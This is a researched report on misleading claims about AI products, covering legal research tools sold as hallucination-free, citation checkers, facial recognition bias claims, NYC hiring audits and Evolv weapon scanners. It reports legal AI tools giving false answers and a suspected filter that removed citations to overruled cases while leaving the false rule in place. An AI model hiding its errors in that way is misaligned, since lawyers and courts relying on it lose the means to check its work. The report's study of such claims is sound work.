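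In 2023, courts began sanctioning lawyers for citing cases invented by chatbots, and legal publishers responded with tools they said avoided the problem. These tools use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a legal database for material relevant to a question, then gives it to a language model to use in its answer. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, said its assistant "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw research tool.

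Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested those claims in spring 2024 with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they could not select them based on which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty questions covered general legal research, including bar exam problems, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts of cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

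The researchers graded every answer by hand. They called an answer hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support a key point. They classed refusals, and correct answers without citations, as incomplete. In the peer-reviewed version, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) report that the three commercial tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of questions. In the table below, the rates that exclude incomplete answers are calculated from the other results.

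| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers | Average words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% | 175 |

A tool can lower its hallucination rate by answering fewer questions. Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI across all 202 questions, but more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI when only complete answers were counted. Longer answers can also raise the rate because they contain more statements that could be wrong. Westlaw's answers were about 60 percent longer than Lexis+ AI's. If Lexis+ AI had written that much more with the same error rate per word, its hallucination rate would have been about 26 percent,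 so length might explain roughly half of the gap between the two.

Many of the errors involved real cases. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI gave a real decision with a real citation. One answer from Westlaw's tool included the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which is impossible. Another gave the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided. A lawyer can discover an invented case with one search, but has to read the opinion to catch errors like these.

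Such answers can still satisfy a narrow definition of "hallucination-free". LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* says the company's promise is "not perfection" but that all linked citations are free of hallucinations. If that means only that each link leads to a real document, the Wilgarten answer complies. Thomson Reuters used the term "hallucination" inconsistently. Magesh and colleagues found that one executive apparently used it only for invented cases, statutes or regulations, while another applied it to any plausible answer that was completely false.

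A fourth reviewer independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grader on 85 percent of them. That is good agreement for difficult legal questions. But if two experts differ on about one answer in seven, a seller cannot support a claim of a near-zero hallucination rate without explaining how it settled the disputed answers.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study did not include Westlaw's main AI research tool. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access three times, so they tested Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on the company's practice guides. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) fairly criticized the paper for using those results to challenge the "nearly zero" statement, which was about the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers put the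 same questions to the Westlaw tool in late May 2024. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that it hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests had found about 90 percent accuracy. In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled their disagreements. Mike Dahn, who ran Westlaw's product management, suggested that the study had included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. He also noted that the product's home page warned of occasional inaccuracies.

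The choice of questions could explain part of the difference. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and say that they were not estimating the error rate in everyday use. However, the tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, which were probably the most artificial. Dahn's reply did not identify the unusual question types or include the company's test questions, so a customer could not check the 90 percent figure. Even if the figure was right, about one answer in ten would contain an error, which is far from "nearly zero".

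In *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate than the study found. It also used the study in its marketing, announcing that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers more than three times as often as Thomson Reuters' product. That was true of Ask Practical Law AI, but in the revised study Lexis+ AI was accurate about one and a half times as often as Westlaw's main research tool.

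### Tests since 2024

LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the researchers tested the first, so the 2024 results cannot support a claim about either company's current products. Later results are mixed. For *VLAIR* (2025), the benchmarking company Vals AI put 200 legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialized products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. When the products gave an answer, they scored between 78 and 81 percent on accuracy. A control group of lawyers working without generative AI scored lower on accuracy, quality of cited sources and presentation.

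Graders could give partial credit to incomplete answers, so these scores are not hallucination rates. The lawyers may also have lost points for brevity. A larger problem is that Vals AI tested only companies that agreed to participate, let them withdraw before publication, and had at least one of them as a customer. The market leaders were missing, as Legal IT Insider noted in *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. If companies withdraw when they expect a poor score, the published results will make the industry look better than it is.

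A test that did include the market leaders was much less favorable. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 states. Westlaw and LexisNexis both advertise AI tools for surveying law across states, and Westlaw promises "comprehensive reports". Westlaw's tool was 58 percent accurate and Lexis+ AI was 64 percent accurate. Westlaw's tool found 91 percent of the legal provisions on the answer key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29 percent of the provisions.

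The answer key, which attorneys at the US Department of Labor had compiled over more than six months, omitted some state laws. STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped to develop, initially scored 83 percent. When the researchers checked its apparent mistakes against the statutes, many proved to be correct answers, and its accuracy rose to 92 percent. They did not make the same corrections for the commercial tools, which had made far more apparent errors. On one question, Lexis+ AI had correctly identified two states that the key omitted, so its true score may be somewhat higher than 64 percent. The 28-point gap between STARA's corrected score and Lexis+ AI's uncorrected score is therefore not a fair comparison, and the gap on the original key was 19 points.

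Court records show that lawyers still submit errors from specialized tools. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found mistakes in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. This count can't be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Afane and colleagues note that most reported incidents have involved general chatbots. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that independent studies of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks, so a buyer will rarely find one that covers the current version of a product.

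### How hallucination detectors work

Some detectors check an answer against a source. They divide the answer into separate claims, find the relevant passage for each, and check whether the passage supports the claim. The results are only as reliable as the source. If a database lacks a case, the detector may report a genuine citation as invented, and if the source is wrong, the detector may mark a false statement as supported.

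Other detectors run the same question through the model several times. A model that invents a case will often invent a different one on the next attempt, so disagreement among the answers is a warning sign. This method needs no database, but it misses mistakes the model makes every time.

A third approach uses a second language model to judge whether an answer contains a hallucination, based on the question, the answer and sometimes source documents. The second model may repeat the first model's factual errors or accept a plausible misreading of a source. Magesh and colleagues graded answers by hand instead because the details of legal authority mattered so much in their test.

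Filters can also hide an error without correcting it. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that after the model wrote an answer, the software removed citations to cases marked as bad law. If so, the filter improved the tool's citation record but made the false statement harder for a lawyer to check.

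### A test of citation checkers

Liu and colleagues also tested how well AI systems catch false legal citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used ChatGPT, and inserted errors into half of them. The errors included nonexistent cases, wrong case names, wrong page numbers, changed words in quotations and misstated rulings. The researchers also added 300 statements that language models had written about case rulings, and 258 of these statements were wrong.

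They held back 390 of the 1,300 entries for testing. Most of the systems could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, taking up to 30 steps for each excerpt. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Errors detected | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no searching | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5, with searching | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with searching | 66.9% | 16.9% |
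| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, with searching | 62.8% | 76.1% |

A company selling the GPT-5 system could truthfully advertise that it catches 84 percent of hallucinated citations, even though about three in five of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors.

Precision would probably be lower in ordinary use. About a quarter of the citations in the full collection were wrong, a much higher share than one would expect in a careful lawyer's brief. If errors were ten times rarer and the systems raised the same number of false alarms, only about 24 percent of Claude Code's flags and about 6 percent of GPT-5's would be correct.

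Many false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 percent of them as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 25 percent, because it more often looked for the case elsewhere. These false-positive rates apply only to unusually difficult citations. The paper does not give an overall rate, and a court would need one to predict how many honest filings a checker would flag.

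Detection rates also varied with the type of error. All but the weakest model found more than 80 percent of the nonexistent cases and wrong names. GPT-5 found 95 percent of the altered quotations and 83 percent of the misstated rulings, but only 53 percent of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official pagination. A seller that tested its detector only on invented cases could therefore advertise a high rate that doesn't reflect how well the detector finds subtler errors. Similarly, LexisNexis's promise about linked citations covers whether a document exists but not whether the answer describes it correctly.

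The scoring rule can make a detector look better than it is. Liu and colleagues counted a flag as correct if the flagged text contained the error or was part of it, so that a system would not lose credit for marking a few extra words. Taken literally, a program that flagged every excerpt in full would also get credit under this rule. Because 758 of the 1,300 entries contain errors, about 58 percent of that program's flags would count as correct. It would get credit for roughly 68 percent of the 1,107 errors without checking anything, and its combined score would be higher than GPT-5's. Nothing suggests that the tested systems did this, but a buyer should ask how precisely a detector had to locate an error.

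Other features of the test can make the detectors look worse than they are. The systems found more than ten citation mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. Because the answer key treated unaltered citations as correct, flagging these real mistakes would lower a system's precision score.

The excerpts were also much easier to check than whole briefs. Half had no more than two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000. GPT-5 used all 30 steps on about 30 percent of the test excerpts, and running out of steps caused more than a third of its missed errors in the categories the researchers examined. A detection rate measured on excerpts would not support an advertisement that promises to check an entire brief.

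## Claims that a system is free of bias

A seller who advertises "no bias" is comparing how its product treats different groups of people. The same software can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. In December 2024 the FTC challenged such a claim by IntelliVision, a California company that sells facial recognition software.

### The IntelliVision case

IntelliVision's parent company built the software into a home security system and a smart-home touch panel, which residents operate by scanning their faces. Such software can mistakenly accept a stranger as a resident (a false match, or false positive) or reject a resident (a false non-match, or miss).

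The table lists four of IntelliVision's claims, most of them from its website, alongside the allegations in the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp.*

| Claim | What the FTC alleged | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| "Zero gender or racial bias" | Error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and the company had no tests to support the claim | False or misleading, or unsupported |
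| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | The software was not among the 100 best on one measure in US government tests | False or misleading |
| Training on "millions of faces" | The company used images of about 100,000 people and altered versions of those images | False or misleading |
| Anti-spoofing "ensures the system cannot be fooled by a photo or video image" | The company's tests could not support a claim without exceptions | False or misleading, or unsupported |

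The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the government tests, and IntelliVision submitted algorithms to it in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The ranking outside the top 100 was for false non-matches when comparing two images. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* adds that another IntelliVision algorithm, which searches a gallery for a matching face, ranked 74th and 95th in two categories. Those rankings are better but still a poor basis for claiming one of the highest accuracy rates on the market.

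The complaint does not give the size of the gaps between groups. It notes that NIST has found gaps in many companies' algorithms, with more false matches for women than for men, and more for African, East Asian and American Indian faces than for Eastern European ones. The allegations therefore contradict the claim of "zero" bias but do not show that IntelliVision's software was more biased than its competitors'.

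Training on 100,000 people is not unusual in itself. MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset academic researchers use, has ten million images of about 100,000 people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. But altering a photograph's lighting or angle does not add a new face. IntelliVision also advertised training on "millions of images", which could have been literally true if it made enough altered versions, but the FTC's charge concerned only the claim about faces.

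IntelliVision settled, so no court tested the allegations. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reported on January 14 that the FTC had received no public comments on the settlement and had approved the final order unanimously. For 20 years, the company will need reliable testing before it makes claims about accuracy or lack of bias.

### What an undefined word commits a seller to

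All five commissioners voted for the complaint. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) explained why he supported the bias charge without accepting that bias means unequal error rates.

Ferguson worried that people would read the complaint as an official definition under which software is unbiased only if its false-positive and false-negative rates are the same for every race and sex. He called the meaning of bias a matter of "philosophical and political dispute". Someone might reasonably ask instead whether the developers meant to discriminate, whether they took care to avoid artificial disparities during training, or whether a disparity reflects a real difference in the world or a limit on knowledge that would cost too much to overcome. Ferguson did not choose among these definitions.

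Ferguson then noted that IntelliVision had used the word "bias" with its customers without defining it. Under the FTC's general rule, the company therefore needed support for every meaning a reasonable customer might have taken from the claim. One such meaning was that the software had equal error rates, which it did not. That was enough for Ferguson to support the charge, whether or not equal error rates are the best definition of fairness.

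Under this reasoning, a claim that a system is free of bias is harder to support when it leaves bias undefined than when it uses any single definition. A seller who wrote "in our March test, the miss rate was 2.0 percent for men and 2.1 percent for women" would need only a sound test with those results, not proof that the software was fair in every other sense.

But defining the term would not always protect the seller. Suppose an ad says "bias-free" in large type and a footnote explains that this means the developers had no discriminatory intent. Ferguson listed that definition, but many buyers would expect the software to work equally well for everyone. As with other disclaimers, the seller would probably need to put the definition in the claim itself, and should avoid a meaning that buyers would not expect.

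Some narrow claims may be provable. Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face scan report* quotes NIST's finding that, for some developers' identification algorithms, differences in false positives were "undetectable". A company with such a result could advertise it, although the result would not cover false negatives or show that the difference was zero.

### Why measures of fairness conflict

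Suppose a lender uses software to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. The software screens 1,000 people from each of two groups. In group A, 200 will default, and in group B, 100 will. In each group, the software flags 80 percent of the people who will default and 10 percent of those who won't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Future defaulters | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 80 |
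| False flags | 80 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 47% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag is much less reliable for group B. A flagged applicant from that group could fairly complain that the lender treats both groups' flags as equally strong evidence. The lender could reduce false flags in group B from 90 to 40 while still catching 80 of its 100 defaulters, which would raise precision there to 67 percent. But the software would then wrongly flag 10 percent of reliable borrowers in group A and 4.4 percent in group B, so those in group A would also have a complaint.

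The conflict follows from the definition of precision. For a base rate $b$, a detection rate $D$ and a precision $P$, the false-positive rate must be

$$F = D \cdot \frac{b}{1-b} \cdot \frac{1-P}{P}$$

If two groups have the same $D$ and $P$ but different base rates, their false-positive rates $F$ must differ unless the tool never makes a false flag, in which case $P$ is 1 and $F$ is 0 in both groups.

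Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that about 30 percent of the people in each group who receive a score of 30 percent should belong to the target class. The second is that people who belong to the class should have the same average score in both groups. The third is that people who do not belong to the class should also have the same average score in both groups.

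A short calculation shows why these conditions conflict. Let $x$ be the average score of people in the target class and $y$ the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate:

$$bx + (1-b)y = b \quad\Rightarrow\quad (1-b)\,y = b\,(1-x)$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups but $b$ differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 0, which means prediction is perfect. Without perfect prediction, the groups must have equal base rates. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human judges as well as software.

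COMPAS is a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will be arrested again. Critics found that it wrongly labeled African-American defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both findings could be correct, so a seller in this position could truthfully advertise equal calibration but would have trouble defending the claim that its tool is "unbiased".

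An unqualified "bias-free" claim would therefore require conditions that usually cannot all hold at once. The seller could argue that ordinary buyers don't think about precision or calibration, and the FTC challenges only reasonable readings of a claim. But even if the claim meant only equal error rates, two problems would remain.

IntelliVision claimed to detect "faces of all ethnicities" without racial bias, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that most studies compare only a few broad groups. Researchers do not know whether performance differs between, for example, Vietnamese and Korean people, or how much skin tone and facial structure each contribute to the known gaps.

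The word "zero" is also a problem, because no sample can show that two error rates are exactly equal. Suppose a test of 1,000 men and 1,000 women finds a miss rate of 2 percent for each. At 95 percent confidence, the true rates could still differ by about 1.2 percentage points in either direction. Reducing that margin to 0.1 points would take about 150,000 people of each sex. A seller can therefore support only a claim that any gap is smaller than a stated size.

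### Rite Aid and errors in use

Even if a system has equal error rates in a test, its buyer may still treat people unequally. In a settlement announced in December 2023, the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC alleged that the company had failed to take reasonable measures to prevent harm in hundreds of stores. Rite Aid used the technology but did not sell it, so the case concerned its conduct toward shoppers.

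From 2012 to 2020 the system wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Staff confronted some of them, made others leave and searched an 11-year-old girl. False-positive rates were higher in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities. The Federation attributes the harm partly to poor photographs and poorly trained employees. It reports that regulators also faulted the company's pre-deployment safeguards.

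The choice of stores also mattered, because Rite Aid had used the system mainly in disproportionately non-white neighborhoods. Suppose the software had wrongly matched one customer in 1,000, whatever their race. If stores scanned 900,000 Black and Asian customers and 100,000 white customers, about 900 Black and Asian customers and 100 white customers would face a false accusation. Even if the software company truthfully advertised equal error rates, the retailer could not cite that claim as evidence that its security system affected all communities equally.

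### Hiring audits in New York City

Errors in face recognition can be counted because there is a correct answer about whose face it is. Audits of hiring software usually compare how often it selects people from each group instead, because an employer rarely learns whether someone it rejected would have done well.

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to get an independent bias audit every year for certain automated hiring and promotion tools. They must publish a summary and notify candidates. The main measure is the *impact ratio*:

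$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 divided by 0.5, which is 0.8. For tools that score candidates, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb.

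Local Law 144 does not set a minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing the result, so a vendor that advertises "audited under Local Law 144" has told customers nothing about the outcome. Even a ratio of 1 is little evidence that a tool chooses applicants well, because software that chose at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every group if enough people applied.

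The audits also cover less than the word "bias" suggests. The law requires results by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls them disparate impact audits for this reason. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not settle whether an auditor should examine only the software or the whole hiring decision. Some auditors go further than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds reviews of a company's governance and risk assessment.

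Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published by November 2024, and 53 percent of them contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding in *Null Compliance* that 96 percent of 386 published ratios were above 0.8. If each of 30 ratios in an audit had an independent 4 percent chance of being below 0.8, about 70 percent of audits would contain at least one low ratio.

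Missing data made many results uncertain. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose 50 more people of unknown sex had applied in the example above. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio about 0.53. If the tool selected them all, the women's rate would be 60 percent, and men would become the less-selected group, with a ratio of about 0.83. When Gerchick and colleagues made similarly extreme assumptions, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28 percent under the more realistic assumption that applicants with missing data had the same demographic mix as the others.

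Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows test data when an employer has too little hiring data, and in some cases the auditors generated candidates' scores with a random-number function. An audit of random scores can't show how the tool treats anyone. Even an audit of real applicants may combine data from several employers and include few or no applicants from the employer that publishes it.

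Vendors have nevertheless drawn broad conclusions from these audits. One wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". This resembles an establishment claim under US advertising law because it cites the audit as proof. However, no audit of selection rates could prove that a system is free of bias. The vendor could instead report the selection-rate ratios, the number and source of the applicants, and how many had missing data.

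### Combined results and products that detect bias

Combining data from different jobs can hide bias even when the records are good. Suppose a hiring system selects 60 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants for one job, and the reverse for another. Both groups have an overall selection rate of 45%, but for each job, the group selected less often has an impact ratio of 0.5.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The employers used software from pymetrics, which recommended or rejected applicants based on how they played online games. Overall, the software recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of about 0.90. But US guidelines assess discrimination job by job. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants,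 82 had a ratio below 0.8 and a gap that was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. Those 82 positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

The company had tried to remove bias from every model it built, and a study it funded found that seven models were constrained in training to avoid adverse impact. The claim "We test every model for bias" could therefore have been true while the claim "our models have no adverse impact" was false. The data end before Local Law 144 took effect, but Bommasani and colleagues warn that the city's guidance still does not address the difference between combined results and results for each position.

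Companies also sell software that performs these checks. Eticas.ai, an auditing firm, built ITACA_144 to automate Local Law 144 audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the firm, list data reliability, the range of groups covered and the impact ratio itself among the problems they met.

A seller can support the claim that such a product calculates the required ratios by showing that the arithmetic is right. "Detects bias" is a much larger claim, since it implies that the product can distinguish a biased tool from a fair one. Suppose the product raises an alarm whenever a ratio is below 0.8, and a hiring tool gives every applicant a 50 percent chance of being selected. With 20 men and 20 women, the product would raise a false alarm about 46 percent of the time. With 500 of each, it would almost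 never do so. It could also miss real bias, as a check of pymetrics' combined results would have done. A seller who claims that a product detects bias should therefore say how large a gap it can find and how many applicants it needs.

### Compliance up to 2026

Researchers who looked at 267 employers found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The missing audits do not prove that employers broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software. The researchers suspected that employers withheld unfavorable audits because publishing evidence of discrimination could invite lawsuits. If so, the published audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are, and a vendor could not safely cite them as evidence about the industry.

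In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of those calls never reached the department.

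The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it now has more money and staff. Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, led the FTC's consumer protection bureau when the agency brought the IntelliVision case. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement under Levine and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Employers who break Local Law 144 risk penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law still sets no limit on the gaps between groups that an audit may reveal.

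## Weapon detectors and the claim of independent testing

A weapon detector set to catch more weapons will usually also stop more people who carry none. Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, makes scanners that screen visitors at schools, hospitals and stadiums. In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv of promising buyers that they could avoid this tradeoff, and of advertising an outside test as "fully independent" after helping to design it. Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on them.

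### Catching weapons and ignoring keys

Evolv's main product, Express, is a walk-through scanner. According to Commissioner Ferguson, who supported the case, it uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects people carry. Evolv advertised that visitors would not have to stop, take off coats and backpacks, or empty their pockets. An investor lawsuit published by the law firm Bernstein Liebhard (2024) quotes the company's promise to "reliably detect guns, improvised explosives, and large knives while ignoring harmless items".

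Either half of that promise might be true at some sensitivity setting. The FTC alleged that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity. It also alleged, according to Ferguson, that the false-positive rate rose to as much as 50 percent at settings where Express detected them better.

In October 2022 an Express scanner at a school in New York State reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which an attacker used to stab a student. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which the FTC says produced a 50 percent false-alarm rate. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that the rate had doubled. If so, the scanner's false-alarm rate was already about 25 percent when it missed the knife.

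Neither account defines the rate, but it is probably the share of people screened who are stopped without cause. If it were the share of alarms that were false, half the alarms would have been for real weapons, which would be surprising at a school. If 1,000 students arrive each morning, a 50 percent rate means about 500 unnecessary checks, which would take more than eight hours of staff time at one minute each.

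Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 to catch more knives. It warned schools that Express would still miss some knives, raise more false alarms and perhaps need more staff. (The FTC's press release says the setting was meant to reduce false positives, which contradicts this warning.) Evolv also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand. The FTC argued that these additions made Express resemble the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

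The extra work also undermined a claim about labor costs. The FTC alleged that Evolv had misrepresented that Express would cut them by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. The investor lawsuit words the claim differently, as "up to 70% lower total cost". According to KSL, the Granite School District in Utah pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for the staff who run the scanners, so staff account for nearly 80 percent of the cost. If Express cut labor costs by 70 percent, the district would have to spend about $833,000 a year on staff to do the same job with metal detectors. To support the 70 percent figure, Evolv would have to compare the two systems at settings that catch similar shares of weapons, because any scanner needs fewer staff if it rarely raises an alarm.

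The case was partly about AI-washing. In its complaint, quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, the FTC called the difference between Express and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction", since Express detects only metal and harmless metal objects can set it off. Yaron Dori, a technology lawyer, notes that the FTC also accused Evolv of "a very deliberate choice" to present the scanner as AI. By then Evolv had toned down some of its advertising, from "weapons-free zones" in September 2022 to "safe zones" two months later and "safer zones" by November 2023, according to the consumer group Truth in Advertising.

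### The "fully independent" test

In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), based at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Express at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. Evolv marketed the resulting report as validation by "a trusted, fully independent third party" that had tested the product under real-world conditions. The FTC alleged that Evolv had not disclosed that it helped design the experiment, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored luncheons at the center's conferences.

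NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* explains that Evolv released a 25-page version of the report, in which Express did relatively well, and withheld a 52-page version. The security research firm IPVM received the longer version by mistake after a public-records request and published it in fall 2022. The longer version showed that Express detected most guns but missed two micro-compact handguns on two passes and detected only 58 percent of knives. For a school worried mainly about knives, the 58 percent figure would have been more useful than anything in the shorter version.

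The FTC charged the statements about the test as a separate deception from the statements about the scanner. Misdescribing the proof would be deceptive even if the product worked perfectly, as with the shaving cream and its fake sandpaper. A school board that cannot run its own trial may trust an outside report far more than a company's brochure, so it matters to them who planned the test and who edited the results.

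Evolv could have had good reasons to help plan the test, such as explaining the scanner's settings. If it had disclosed that help, buyers could have judged how much it mattered by their own standard of independence. Cutting unfavorable results is harder to excuse, because even a reader who knew that Evolv had taken part would have assumed that the published report included the important failures. The allegation about the luncheons is the weakest of the three, because sponsorship alone does not show that NCS4 changed anything.

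According to Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims*, the BBC had reported earlier in 2024 that Evolv's statements about the UK government testing and approving its technology were untrue.

The settlement, set out in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), took effect when a federal magistrate judge signed it on December 5. It allows Evolv to make claims about weapon detection, false alarms, speed, labor costs or "testing, or the results of any testing" only if they are not misleading and Evolv already holds competent and reliable evidence for them. NBC Chicago and EFF both wrongly describe the order as forbidding Evolv to make statements on these subjects.

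Evolv told NBC Chicago that the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products and had objected only to past marketing. But the FTC's allegation that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings is about efficacy as well as wording, even though the agency did not allege that the scanner never works. Investors had also sued, alleging that the company overstated the scanner's effectiveness and improperly recorded revenue from unpaid trials. In April 2026, they asked a court to preliminarily approve a $15 million settlement, according to Law360's *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation*.

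### Alarms in the subway and in a school district

New York City tried Express at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. The police released the results in a four-sentence statement after repeated requests from City & State (2024). The 2,749 scans detected 12 knives and no guns, and there were 118 false positives.

If each knife set off one alarm, there were 130 alarms and overall precision was 12 out of 130, or about 9 percent. Precision for guns was zero. Overall precision would be lower if some of the knives were legal. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports that the police would not say whether the knives were illegal weapons or ordinary pocket knives, which riders may carry.

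Records from Dorchester County, Maryland, cover many more scans. Cera and Koppelman obtained the totals for seven months of screening in the county's schools and reported them in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*. The percentages below are calculated from the two sets of figures, assuming that no scan produced more than one alarm.

| | New York subway | Dorchester County schools |
|---|---|---|
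| Scans | 2,749 | 145,460 |
| Alarms | 130 | 33,515 |
| Weapons found | 12 knives, no guns | 123, including guns and knives |
| Share of scans that set off an alarm | 4.7% | 23% |
| Share of alarms that found a weapon | about 9% | about 0.4% |

Dorchester's staff therefore dealt with about 272 alarms for each weapon they confirmed. The gap between the two places does not show that Express worked better in the subway, because the operators may have chosen different settings, students carry more laptops and binders, and adults may carry more pocket knives.

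Neither set of figures gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many weapons got through. The Legal Aid Society called the subway trial "objectively a failure", and the false alarms support some of that criticism. But finding no guns could mean that Express missed them, that no scanned rider had one, or that riders with guns refused the search or used another entrance. The police did not say how many riders refused. They also did not say how many officers the scanners required, so the trial could not test the claim about labor either. Gizmodo reported that Evolv's chief executive at the time had said the subway was not a good use for the product.

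### Why many schools kept Evolv

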